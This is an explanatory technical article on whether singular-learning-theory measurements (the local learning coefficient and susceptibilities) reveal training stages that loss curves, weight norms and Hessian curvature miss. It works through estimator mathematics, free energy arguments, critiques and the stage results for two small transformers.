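# Do learning-coefficient and susceptibility measurements add information beyond loss curves and cheap training metrics?

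## The measurements and the charge against them

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, in many small steps that lower its prediction error. A language model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody decides by hand what they encode. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to understand a network by measuring it at many points during training and looking for moments when its internal organisation changes.

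Much of this work draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Timaeus, a research organisation that Jesse Hoogland directs, have turned parts of the theory into measurements for real networks. The best known is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A newer one is the susceptibility, which concerns single components of a network and single kinds of data.

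These measurements take much more computation than the metrics people already record when training networks, because each one requires sampling many variations of the network. People disagree about whether they add any information that those metrics lack.

### What the ordinary records contain

Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 2.3 for one tenth. The loss curve plots the average loss over a large amount of text against training steps.

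Per-token loss is the loss on one token, or the average loss over one position in the text or one kind of token. If it falls at the five-hundredth position and stays the same at the fifth, the network has probably begun to use information from earlier in the text. The overall average would obscure this difference between positions.

Three further quantities describe the weights and the loss landscape around them. The loss landscape pictures the loss as a height above the space of all possible weight settings, and training moves downhill through it. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. The gradient norm is the length of that list taken as a vector, and it measures how steep the landscape is at the current weights. Training already computes the gradient at every step. The weight norm is the length of the vector of weights. The Hessian trace measures curvature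 by adding up, over all directions, how sharply the slope changes. It takes more computation than the norms, but a researcher can estimate it from a checkpoint in a few extra passes through the network.

### The local learning coefficient

A neural network's landscape is full of directions in which the weights can move with little or no change in loss. This property is degeneracy, and the LLC measures how much of it there is around a given point. Take a minimum w* of the loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by no more than some small amount ε. These settings fill a certain volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and near zero it follows a power law:

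V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some loss landscapes, a power of log ε also multiplies the right-hand side, but λ is unchanged.) A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the threshold falls, so there are many ways to change the weights with little increase in loss.

In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Murfet what the coefficient is, and Murfet answered with sums of squares. Suppose the loss near its minimum looks like x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀². Then λ is half the number of squares, which is 5. If only eight of the ten weights appear in the sum, the other two can change without affecting the loss, and λ is 4. Cutting ε to a quarter shrinks the volume by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 in the first landscape and 4⁴ = 256 in the second. With no degeneracy, λ equals half the number of weights, which is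 its maximum.

Nobody can compute such volumes directly for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimator that Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei had introduced:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( mean of ℓₙ(w) over sampled w − ℓₙ(w*) )

In this formula w* stands for the weights at the checkpoint, ℓₙ for the average loss on n data samples, and w for a nearby weight setting. The sampler should visit each w with a probability proportional to

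exp( −nβ ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples. The localization strength γ sets how strongly samples are penalized for distance from the checkpoint. Without that penalty, they would drift away permanently along directions that barely change the loss.

A short calculation that ignores the distance penalty shows why this product should equal the exponent. When the volume below an excess loss ε grows as ε^λ, the density of weight space at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler multiplies this density by exp(−nβε). The average of ε under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. In the sum of squares, each squared weight adds 1/(2nβ) to the average excess loss, and so one half to the estimate, while a free weight adds nothing.

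The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at the checkpoint, SGLD repeatedly moves the weights down the gradient on a small random batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards the checkpoint, and adds random noise. The researcher averages the loss over the weights SGLD visits and subtracts the loss at the checkpoint. Where the landscape is highly degenerate, the noise can move the weights some distance without raising the loss, so the estimate is low.

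The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the formula anyway and get stable estimates as long as γ is large enough. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an explanatory post on the method, warns that away from a minimum the estimate can be negative, which happens when the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint had. Murfet told Filan that for language models the absolute values are most likely wrong, and that he trusts their changes over training more. The case for the LLC as a record of development therefore depends on how the estimate changes over training, much as any reading of the loss curve depends on its shape.

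Hoogland and colleagues divide that curve into stages by smoothing it lightly, differentiating it with respect to the logarithm of training time, and placing a stage boundary at each plateau, where the derivative is close to zero. The idea comes from the Bayesian theory, where a learner that sees more and more data can settle for a while on one kind of solution and then switch rather abruptly to a more accurate and more complex one. A plateau in the LLC would then mark a period when the model has settled on one kind of solution. Hoogland and colleagues present the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training as an analogy, and Murfet said in the interview that it has no rigorous justification yet. The procedure yields five stages when applied to a language model with about three million weights.

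### Readings for parts of a network

A single LLC per checkpoint describes the whole network on all its data. For a refined LLC, the researcher samples only the weights inside one component and freezes the rest, computes the loss on only one kind of text, or does both. The component is usually an attention head, a part of a transformer (the architecture of most language models) that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

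Susceptibility measurements also start from weights sampled near a checkpoint. For each sample, researchers record how much the change in a chosen component affects the total loss and how high the loss is on particular data, such as computer code. The susceptibility is the covariance of these two numbers across the samples. It is large when they move together and near zero when changing the component doesn't affect how well the network predicts that data.

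### The claim of hidden stages

In 2024, when the first version of the stage study came out, one of its researchers wrote of "several additional 'hidden' transitions" in the discussion under *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. Murfet told Filan that the stages differ in content "in a way that isn't visible in the loss curve mostly".

In the same discussion, one of the researchers defined a "hidden" change as one "not easily visible in the loss or other metrics that you would normally track". This is stricter than being invisible in the loss alone, since a stage that leaves the loss flat but shows up plainly in the weight norm would not count. The abstract of the 2025 paper does not use the word. It claims that changes in degeneracy coincide with significant changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour, and calls this suggestive evidence of a link. All of that could be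 true even if the loss curve bent at the same moments.

There is good reason to expect the loss curve to hide some changes, because the loss is an average over thousands of small tasks and a circuit that serves one of them may barely move it. Murfet gave the example of a network that is memorising the names of US presidents while an unrelated structure forms elsewhere in it. The memorising keeps lowering the loss, so the curve cannot show a plateau even if the other structure has reached one. This argument does not by itself favour the LLC, though, because a researcher could also undo the averaging by looking at per-token loss, which requires no sampling. An LLC for the whole network is also a single number that sums over everything the network is learning.

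### The charge and where it comes from

The charge is that the stage boundaries mostly coincide with bumps, bends and plateaus in curves that take almost no compute to produce, so the LLC only relabels what a careful reader of the training logs could already have marked. The charge circulates mainly in forum comments and conversation, and it has no canonical statement. One thread disputing the usefulness of this work is under Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), a post that explains the theory and does not itself make the charge.

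Among named sources, Filan comes closest to making this charge, but only mildly. When Murfet said that the stages were mostly not visible in the loss curve, Filan answered, "It is a little bit visible." Murfet agreed and compared it to the "induction bump", a small irregularity in the loss that earlier researchers had linked to the formation of the induction circuit, the attention heads that together continue a sequence seen earlier in the same text. Filan then conceded that the stages were not obvious from the curve and that people had not known about them beforehand. Murfet thought that inferring the stages from the little bumps alone would be reading tea leaves, but that the bumps become believable once one knows the stages are there.

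That exchange is not enough to support the charge. It concerns only the loss curve in one study, and both speakers accept that hindsight helped. Hindsight also helped in interpreting the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues first divided training into stages at the plateaus, then searched for changes in behaviour and structure to interpret each stage. In the language model, they found such changes for four stages and no significant ones for the fifth. Without that search, the plateaus in the LLC curve would be unexplained. A fair comparison would therefore allow later interpretation for both the loss and LLC curves, or for neither.

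A blunter form of the charge, which doesn't depend on loss curves, is that researchers can test each checkpoint of a small network directly for the abilities they care about, such as continuing repeated sequences or closing brackets. For known abilities this objection is hard to answer, since the direct test is better evidence than any geometric proxy. It has less force where nobody knows what to test for, which is the situation the measurements are ultimately meant for. The published studies mostly concern abilities that researchers could check by other means, because that is how one validates a new instrument. These studies can show that the LLC responds to real changes, but they can't easily show that it would have found a change nobody was looking for.

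Two other criticisms are easy to confuse with this one. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is mainly about generalisation, and disputes that the theory explains why networks do well on data they have not seen. Whether the LLC is useful or redundant for tracking training is a separate question. The second criticism, which Filan raised and Murfet took seriously, is that large models may not go through distinct transitions. If they do not, there is little for any metric to detect.

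The answer matters because researchers propose using these measurements to monitor AI training. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an overview of AI-safety research, gives the aim as detecting developmental moments to predict when dangerous capabilities emerge and to intervene early. A monitor that only repeats what the loss curve and the weight norm already show would not be worth running.

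### Four senses of "adds information"

People who argue about redundancy often have different things in mind. At least four need separating:

1. New boundary: the LLC curve has a stage boundary at a training step where none of the cheap metrics has a visible feature.
2. Quiet change: the LLC or a susceptibility moves substantially while the loss is nearly flat.
3. Location: the measurement identifies which component of the network changed, or on which data its behaviour changed.
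4. Prediction: someone who already knows the cheap metrics can predict an independently measured event better by also knowing the LLC or the susceptibilities.

The charge most directly addresses the claim that these measurements find new boundaries, and the test of that claim depends heavily on the rules of comparison. Those rules must specify which easily computed metrics count and how close two features must be to count as the same boundary. A boundary can't be located more precisely than the checkpoint spacing allows, so two features less than one interval apart should be treated as coinciding. Critics also have an unfair advantage if they can search dozens of curves afterwards, since some fluctuation in one of them will fall close to almost any step. The cleanest procedure would fix the list of metrics beforehand and apply the same smoothing and plateau rule to all of them.

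A change that barely affects the loss is easier to demonstrate but proves less. In one stage of the second network in the study by Hoogland and colleagues, a small transformer that learns linear regression, the loss fell by only 0.05 while the estimated LLC dropped by 44. The loss alone would have been a poor indicator of that change. But other metrics also take little compute, and if a network's weights shrink or its loss landscape flattens during a plateau, the weight norm or the Hessian trace would show it. Such a change fully answers the charge only if those metrics barely moved as well.

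Total loss is a poor baseline for measurements meant to locate a change within a model. It gives one number per checkpoint and cannot point to an attention head, so any refined measurement trivially outperforms it. Better baselines are per-token loss, which can show which data the change affected, and simple tests on components, such as the norm of one head's weights or the rise in loss when a researcher switches that head off. Proponents accept that other methods may work too. In another AXRP episode, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told Filan that heads with different functions have different refined-LLC curves over training, and that the heads can be sorted automatically by those curves. He added, "I think you can do that using a bunch of other techniques".

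Prediction is the strictest sense, and the closest to what a monitor has to do. Let E be the step at which some event happens, measured without using either the loss or the LLC; the moment when certain heads start to attend to earlier copies of the current sequence would do. Let C be the cheap metrics up to some earlier step, and L the LLC estimates up to that same step. The LLC adds information if E still depends on L after one has taken C into account, or in the notation of information theory, if

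I(E; L | C) > 0

In practice this means fitting one predictor of E on C and another on C and L together, then comparing their errors on held-out training runs. A correlation between L and E is not enough, because both may follow the loss. The test also needs many runs, since each run gives only one value of E.

A measurement can add one kind of information without adding another. If an LLC boundary falls exactly on a bump in the loss, the loss curve already shows that boundary, but refined LLCs from the same checkpoints may still identify the head that caused the bump.

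## What a learning coefficient can register that loss and curvature cannot

Singular learning theory has a formula for how a Bayesian learner divides probability among regions of weight space. The formula gives a specific reason to expect a model to change in ways that leave its loss flat.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over all weight settings, and multiplies it by how probable each setting makes the data. For n samples with average loss ℓₙ(w), that factor is exp(−nℓₙ(w)). The product, rescaled so that it adds up to one, is the posterior. The free energy of a region W is minus the logarithm of the unscaled posterior mass inside it:

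Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral running over W

Low free energy means high posterior probability. If two regions differ by 5, the lower one is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable.

The volume law V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ is enough to evaluate this roughly. Let W surround a minimum w*. Weights with excess loss ε enter the integral with a factor exp(−nε), so only those with excess loss up to about 1/n contribute much, and their volume is about c · n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

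Fₙ(W) ≈ nℓₙ(w*) + λ log n

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) builds its estimator on this local version. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the global version with two smaller terms. The first is −(m−1) log log n, where m is the multiplicity, the whole number that governs the extra power of log ε in some volume laws. The second is a remainder that does not grow with n and includes the effects of the constant c and the prior.

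In the free energy, loss is multiplied by the number of samples n and the learning coefficient λ only by log n, so λ matters less relative to loss as n grows. One unit of λ has the same effect as 0.0069 of loss at a thousand samples, and 0.000014 at a million.

### Two kinds of transition

Take two regions A and B, each around its own minimum. To leading order, B is the more probable one when

n(ℓ_B − ℓ_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n < 0

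Suppose B has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5. Then B becomes more probable than A once n/log n exceeds 500, at about 4,200 samples. The switch is quick, with A more than 300 times as probable as B at 3,500 samples and B more than 1,600 times as probable as A at 5,000. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes the posterior as jumping between neighbourhoods in this way, and notes that the jumps make it hard to diagnose whether learning has gone wrong. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) counts a swap between any two regions in the free-energy ranking as a local transition, and reserves "global" for a swap that changes the most probable region.

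In this example the loss falls while λ rises, so the loss curve has at least a chance of showing the change.

If A and B have the same loss and λ is lower by 2 in B, the terms in n cancel and the odds for B grow as n². In this sense, λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among equal-loss alternatives, as *Patterning* (2026) puts it. When the posterior moves from A to B, λ falls but the loss stays level, so a loss curve would not show the move. The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues has stages that look roughly like this, with a falling LLC and very little change in loss.

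However, the two-term formula puts B ahead of A from the start, so it gives no reason for the posterior to switch at any particular moment. A switch depends on the smaller terms. If A starts with an advantage of 20, because the prior gives it more weight or because its constant c is larger, B overtakes it when 2 log n reaches 20, at about 22,000 samples. The two-term formula therefore predicts a preference for lower λ, but not when a network will show it. Murfet told Filan that unknown smaller terms could even prevent the predicted transitions, including in toy systems, so the theory needed an experimental check.

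Under the formula, if B has a higher loss and a lower λ than A, more data can only move the posterior from B to A. A Bayesian learner should therefore not give up accuracy for simplicity as its data accumulate.

### What the exponent contains that curvature does not

A quiet transition does not show up in the loss, but it might still show up in the curvature. This depends on what λ contains, as three example losses with two weights each illustrate.

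For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, they fill a rounded square whose sides shrink as ε^(1/4), so its area shrinks as ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so the low-loss weights form a cross whose arms get thinner away from the origin. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

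| Loss | λ at the origin | Area with loss below 10⁻⁸ | Hessian at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.00000003 | 2 in each direction |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 0.0004 | zero |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 0.08 | zero |

The last two areas differ by a factor of about 200, but the two losses have identical Hessians. The trace, largest eigenvalue and rank are all zero for both, as they would be for a loss that is flat everywhere and has λ = 0.

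Curvature can also vary while the learning coefficient stays the same. The loss aw₁² + bw₂² has λ = 1 for all positive a and b, but its Hessian trace, 2(a + b), can take any positive value. The area where the loss is below ε is πε/√(ab), so a and b change the constant factor but not the exponent of ε, which is λ. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the broadness of a basin.

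Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. This is useful for networks built from ReLU units, for example, which pass positive inputs on and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling generally changes the weight norm and the Hessian trace, but not λ. In principle, then, λ could distinguish a real reorganisation from a mere rescaling.

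It is less clear how much of this goes beyond curvature in a real network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measure the change in a network's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The Hessian of this divergence at the checkpoint is the Fisher information matrix, whose rank is the number of independent ways small weight changes alter the predictions. The paper proves that λ is exactly half this rank wherever the rank is constant nearby. At such points λ depends only on the number of constrained directions, which is different from the trace but is still second-order information.

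The quartic examples are points where this condition fails. Freezing some of the weights can create such points. The loss (y + x²)² satisfies the condition at the origin, where λ = 1/2. Freezing y at zero reduces the loss to x⁴ and lowers λ to 1/4. A refined LLC for one component can therefore reflect higher-order degeneracy even where the full network has none.

### How an estimate turns into a curvature reading

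So far λ has meant the exact exponent, but an estimate of it comes from samples drawn at a fixed temperature and within a limited distance of the checkpoint. For a purely quadratic loss, we can calculate the estimate's value.

Write τ for the inverse temperature, in the place of nβ, and r for the sampling radius, the standard deviation of the Gaussian that keeps samples near the checkpoint (r² is 1/γ). Let the loss rise from the checkpoint as ½(μ₁u₁² + μ₂u₂² + …), where uᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and μᵢ the curvature there. The sampler's density in that direction is proportional to exp(−½(τμᵢ + 1/r²)uᵢ²), which is a Gaussian with variance r²/(1 + τr²μᵢ). The average excess loss, multiplied by τ and summed over all directions, is

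estimate = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

A direction with τr²μ far above 1 contributes almost exactly 1/2, however steep it is. A direction with τr²μ far below 1 contributes about ½τr²μ, which is proportional to its curvature. So when τr² is large, the estimate is half the number of curved directions, which is the true λ of a quadratic loss. When τr² is small, the estimate is a constant times the Hessian trace, and it takes much more compute than calculating the trace directly.

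Compare a landscape with curvatures (100, 0, 0, 0) and one with (25, 25, 25, 25). Both have trace 100.

| | Curvatures (100, 0, 0, 0) | Curvatures (25, 25, 25, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact λ | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Estimate at τr² = 1 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| Estimate at τr² = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Estimate at τr² = 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.049 |

At τr² = 1, the learning-coefficient estimate separates the landscapes almost as well as the exact exponent does, while the Hessian trace cannot separate them at all. At τr² = 0.001, the estimate barely separates them, so whether it adds information beyond the trace depends on the settings.

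Estimates can also differ when λ is the same. Curvatures (100, 100) and (1, 1) both give λ = 1, but at τr² = 0.01 the estimates are 0.50 and 0.01. A fall in the estimated LLC during training may therefore mean only that the landscape has become less steep, with no change in the number of constrained directions. The formula assumes that the sampler has reached equilibrium. Ji and colleagues also work out the case of a short run, where each direction's weight depends on the step size and number of steps as well.

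Higher-order degeneracy is even easier to miss. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ should contribute 1/4 to the learning coefficient, but when the radius r is small it contributes only about 3τr⁴, which is 0.003 at r = 0.1 and τ = 10.

Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100 for their language model, and nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3 for the regression transformer. These give τr² of about 0.22 and 5. Under the quadratic formula, a direction contributes at least half of its full share if its curvature exceeds about 4.6 in the language model or 0.2 in the regression transformer. Whether the estimates counted directions or summed curvature can't be determined from the settings alone, because it also depends on the curvatures. The measurements that distinguish these two cases come from a model with a billion parameters.

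These temperatures are also far from the one in the theory. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which would make nβ about 76,000 for the roughly one million samples in the regression experiment. Hoogland and colleagues chose a much smaller nβ because a larger one requires smaller sampling steps, and then bigger batches and longer runs to explore the neighbourhood.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

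Most checkpoints are on a slope, yet the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint as if it were the lowest value nearby.

Ji and colleagues calculate the damage for a single direction of curvature 1 whose true minimum lies at distance b from the checkpoint:

estimate = τ / (2(τ + γ)) − τ²b²(τ + 2γ) / (2(τ + γ)²)

With τ and γ both at 100, the estimate is 0.25 when the checkpoint is at the minimum, zero when it is about 0.08 away, and −0.125 when it is 0.1 away. The exact λ at the minimum is 1/2 wherever the checkpoint is.

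Raising γ keeps the sampler from running far down the slope, but it has a price. When localization is strong, the same calculation for many directions reduces to approximately

τr² · (½ × Hessian trace − τ × squared gradient norm)

Both quantities in the bracket are on the list of cheap metrics, so the setting that makes the estimator stable mid-training also pushes it towards a mixture of the metrics it is supposed to improve on. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that the estimate measures degeneracy. A researcher would also have to show that τr²μ stays well above 1 in a good share of the directions.

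The main defence is empirical. Lau and colleagues recovered known coefficients at weights found by ordinary training, which need not be exact minima, and later work on small autoencoders got sensible values further from a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues say that this success is surprising and that explaining it is an open problem. They suggest that the estimator may be returning the LLC of some other landscape, not yet identified, in which the current weights are at a critical point.

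A more direct fix is to change the loss. If the researcher measures the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, the checkpoint is always a minimum, because the divergence is zero there and never negative. Ji and colleagues do this, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same divergence to measure local volumes far from any minimum of the original loss, without an ad hoc localizing term. But this measures something slightly different. A weight change that improves the predictions lowers the original loss but raises the divergence, so the method counts it as a constrained direction. The result describes how freely the weights can move without changing the network's current behavior. That seems reasonable to track during training, though the free energy formula is about fitting the data and does not directly apply to it.

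### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

The free energy argument describes a learner that spreads probability over all weights and receives more and more data. In contrast, training updates a single set of weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps computed from random batches. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that SGD runs on a loss defined by a fixed data sample, and that whether singularities explain its path is still an open question.

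Two papers partly connect the theory, which describes Bayesian learning, to training with SGD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions under which SGD behaves like sampling from a Bayesian posterior at some temperature: the batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise varies slowly with the weights and is equally strong in all directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but argues that SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it appears, since Khan and Rue derived SGD as an approximation to a general Bayesian update rule.

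Real networks break these conditions. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), their gradient noise varies with direction and location, and SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes a related point about the order of limits. Descent without noise can stay in a local minimum forever, but a noisy sampler does not get trapped if it reaches equilibrium before the noise is turned down.

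This matters most for the quiet transition. Given enough data, a Bayesian learner with two equally accurate solutions ends up at the one with lower λ, but a network trained by SGD may stay where it is. Evidence that it moves has to come from experiments, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link between the theory and stagewise training by SGD as conjectural. The objection weakens the case for reading a plateau in the LLC as a Bayesian phase. It does much less harm to the estimate itself, because the local geometry around a checkpoint is the same however the network arrived there.

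### Vaintrob's finite-data criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote a paper that uses the LLC estimator on modular addition, objects that the formula can fail even for a perfect Bayesian learner. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that it holds for a fixed network as n goes to infinity. But in the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee the result grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights, which is very large. He concedes that worst cases prove little, since many mathematical models work far outside the conditions that guarantee them.

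Vaintrob also argues that exact singularities are fragile. The loss 0.0001w² + w⁴ has λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. Without that term, λ would be 1/4. Yet the two losses are practically the same until the excess loss falls to about 10⁻⁸, so a learner with far fewer than a hundred million samples would behave as if the exponent were 1/4. Small imperfections of this kind are everywhere in a real network. Vaintrob's example is the factorisation of a weight matrix whose singular values (the strengths of its independent components) fade gradually, with no clean gap between large and negligible ones. Setting the small values to zero, as a singular model does, gives the wrong growth of the free energy. He leaves out much of the mathematics behind this claim.

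A later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, analyzes a network with 128 hidden units and 256 weights that is trained to output zero for every input. The network's possible errors break down into a series of patterns, each with more wiggles and a much smaller effect on the loss than the last. With n samples, patterns that add less than about 1/n to the loss make no difference. More patterns matter as n grows, so Vaintrob argues that the estimated LLC should rise roughly as the square of log n, whereas under the asymptotic theory it would be constant. His sampling experiment agreed with this, though he warns that sampling at low temperature is finicky.

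Vaintrob's post gave too high a value for the exact coefficient, and both a commenter and Watanabe corrected him. He maintains that the main point stands. But the correction lowers the value that the estimate has to reach, so his original figures for how much data that takes are unreliable. The commenter also pointed out that the coefficient does not grow with width in a two-layer linear network, and Vaintrob agreed that it is much lower there. How badly the asymptotic formula fails seems to depend a good deal on the architecture.

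Vaintrob regards the learning-coefficient estimate as a sound measure of effective degeneracy at a given scale, but objects to treating it as the geometric exponent of a singularity. His example also supports the case against relying on curvature, because every second derivative of the loss is zero at the solution he considers, while the estimate there is positive and changes with scale.

The free energy argument also holds in a modified form at finite n, where a Bayesian learner weighs n times the loss against −log V(1/n), the negative logarithm of the volume of weights within about 1/n of the minimum loss. For a quadratic basin with d weights, this volume term is (d/2) log n + ½ Σ log μᵢ plus a constant, so it depends on curvature as well as the exponent. The posterior can therefore move between two regions with the same loss and the same λ because one is flatter. Both an LLC estimate and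 the Hessian could detect that move.

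## Loss, weight norm, curvature and learning coefficient on the same training runs

Testing whether the LLC adds information beyond metrics that take less compute requires measuring both on the same checkpoints. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded both for two small transformers in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the preprint of the 2025 stage study. The two versions differ in a few places that matter here.

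The first network is a two-layer language model with 3.4 million weights, eight attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. It trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens of text, at a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps).

The second network has 51,717 weights and solves small regression problems. Each problem has a hidden vector t of four random numbers. The network receives up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is the product t·x plus noise, and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Since t is new in each problem, the network has to infer it from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The loss is the squared error averaged over the positions in the sequence. Training takes 500,000 steps.

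### How the boundaries are placed

Before looking for plateaus, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting a smooth curve to scattered points. If the LLC rises before a boundary and falls after it, or the reverse, the slope of the smoothed curve must pass through zero, which makes the boundary easy to find. If the LLC rises on both sides, the slope only becomes small. For these cases, they count a step as a boundary when the absolute slope is at a local minimum and below a set tolerance.

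They name four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the training step t or its logarithm, and the tolerance. These choices matter much more for some boundaries than for others. By the chain rule,

dλ/d(log t) = t · dλ/dt

Since t is positive, the per-step and log-time slopes are zero at the same step. Once the smooth curve is fixed, the four of the eight boundaries where the LLC changes direction therefore do not depend on the time axis or the tolerance. At the other four, the LLC moves in the same direction before and after, and all four choices affect them. The factor t also makes a fixed tolerance stricter late in training, because a drift of 0.001 per step gives a log-time slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000.

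In the 2024 version, a looser tolerance adds four candidate boundaries for the regression network, at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps, so the five stages become nine. Hoogland and colleagues could match nearly all of the nine with some change in behaviour or structure. The finer division may also be real, but with enough metrics to choose from, researchers might be able to find a match for almost any division.

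### The ten stages

The stages of the language model are LM1 to LM5, and those of the regression network are LR1 to LR5. Each rate in the fourth column is the stage's drop in loss divided by the number of times the step count doubled during that stage. The last two columns describe the boundary at the end of each stage.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Loss drop per doubling of steps | Change in LLC | Loss at the boundary | Hessian at the boundary |
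|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | – | +26.4 | steep initial fall slows | not reported |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | 0.43 | +22.5 | average rate barely changes | not reported |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | 0.47 | −1.57 | a bump follows the LLC's fall | not reported |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | 0.40 | +8.62 | average rate roughly halves | not reported |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | 0.22 | +1.77 | end of training | end of training |
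| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | – | +21.4 | visible | no turn reported |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | 0.42 | +149 | visible, rate drops tenfold | already falling since about 20,000 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | 0.042 | −12.3 | average rate barely changes | turns upward at about 120,000 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | 0.037 | −44.1 | average rate barely changes | no turn reported |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | 0.045 | +3.56 | end of training | end of training |

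The table has no column for the weight norm because there are no findings to put in it. Hoogland and colleagues plot the weight norm, loss and LLC for both networks, fit the same kind of smooth curve to all three, and show the slopes. But they apply the plateau rule only to the LLC, so half of the fair comparison described earlier is missing.

In the regression network, the loss clearly shows the ends of LR1 and LR2, as Hoogland and colleagues point out. After that, it barely distinguishes one stage from the next. It falls by about 0.04 per doubling in each of the last three stages, while the LLC drops by 12 in the first of them, drops by 44 in the second, and rises slightly in the third.

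The language model is a less clear case. Hoogland and colleagues say that its test loss, unlike the regression network's, has no clear plateaus. The rates support this for the boundary at 6,500 steps, where the loss falls about equally fast before and after. At 8,500 steps, however, the average rate hides a bump. In an appendix on a one-layer version of the model, they mention that the fall in the LLC during LM3 "precedes a noticeable bump in the loss function", so someone reading only the loss curve would have had a reason to look closely just after LM3. The rate also drops by about half after 17,000 steps, but a stage average can't show whether the loss curve flattened suddenly or gradually.

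The study also omits two other comparisons that need little compute. It reports no gradient norm for either network, and it has no change-point test on per-token loss, a statistical procedure that finds the steps at which a curve's trend shifts. The data for such a test exist for the language model. Hoogland and colleagues plot the loss at thirteen positions, from the first token to the thousandth, and they saved a checkpoint every ten steps. Testing those thirteen curves would take only ordinary passes through the network and no sampling of weights. Without this test, the study can show that some boundaries are hard to see in the average loss, but not that they are absent from the loss at every position.

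### Where curvature and the learning coefficient part ways

Hoogland and colleagues computed the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian for the regression network, on a batch of 1,024 samples. Curvature and the LLC rise together in the first part of LR2. Curvature starts to fall at about 20,000 steps, while the LLC continues to rise until 40,000. Both fall in the first part of LR3. Curvature rises again from about 120,000 steps, just before the LLC begins its largest decline.

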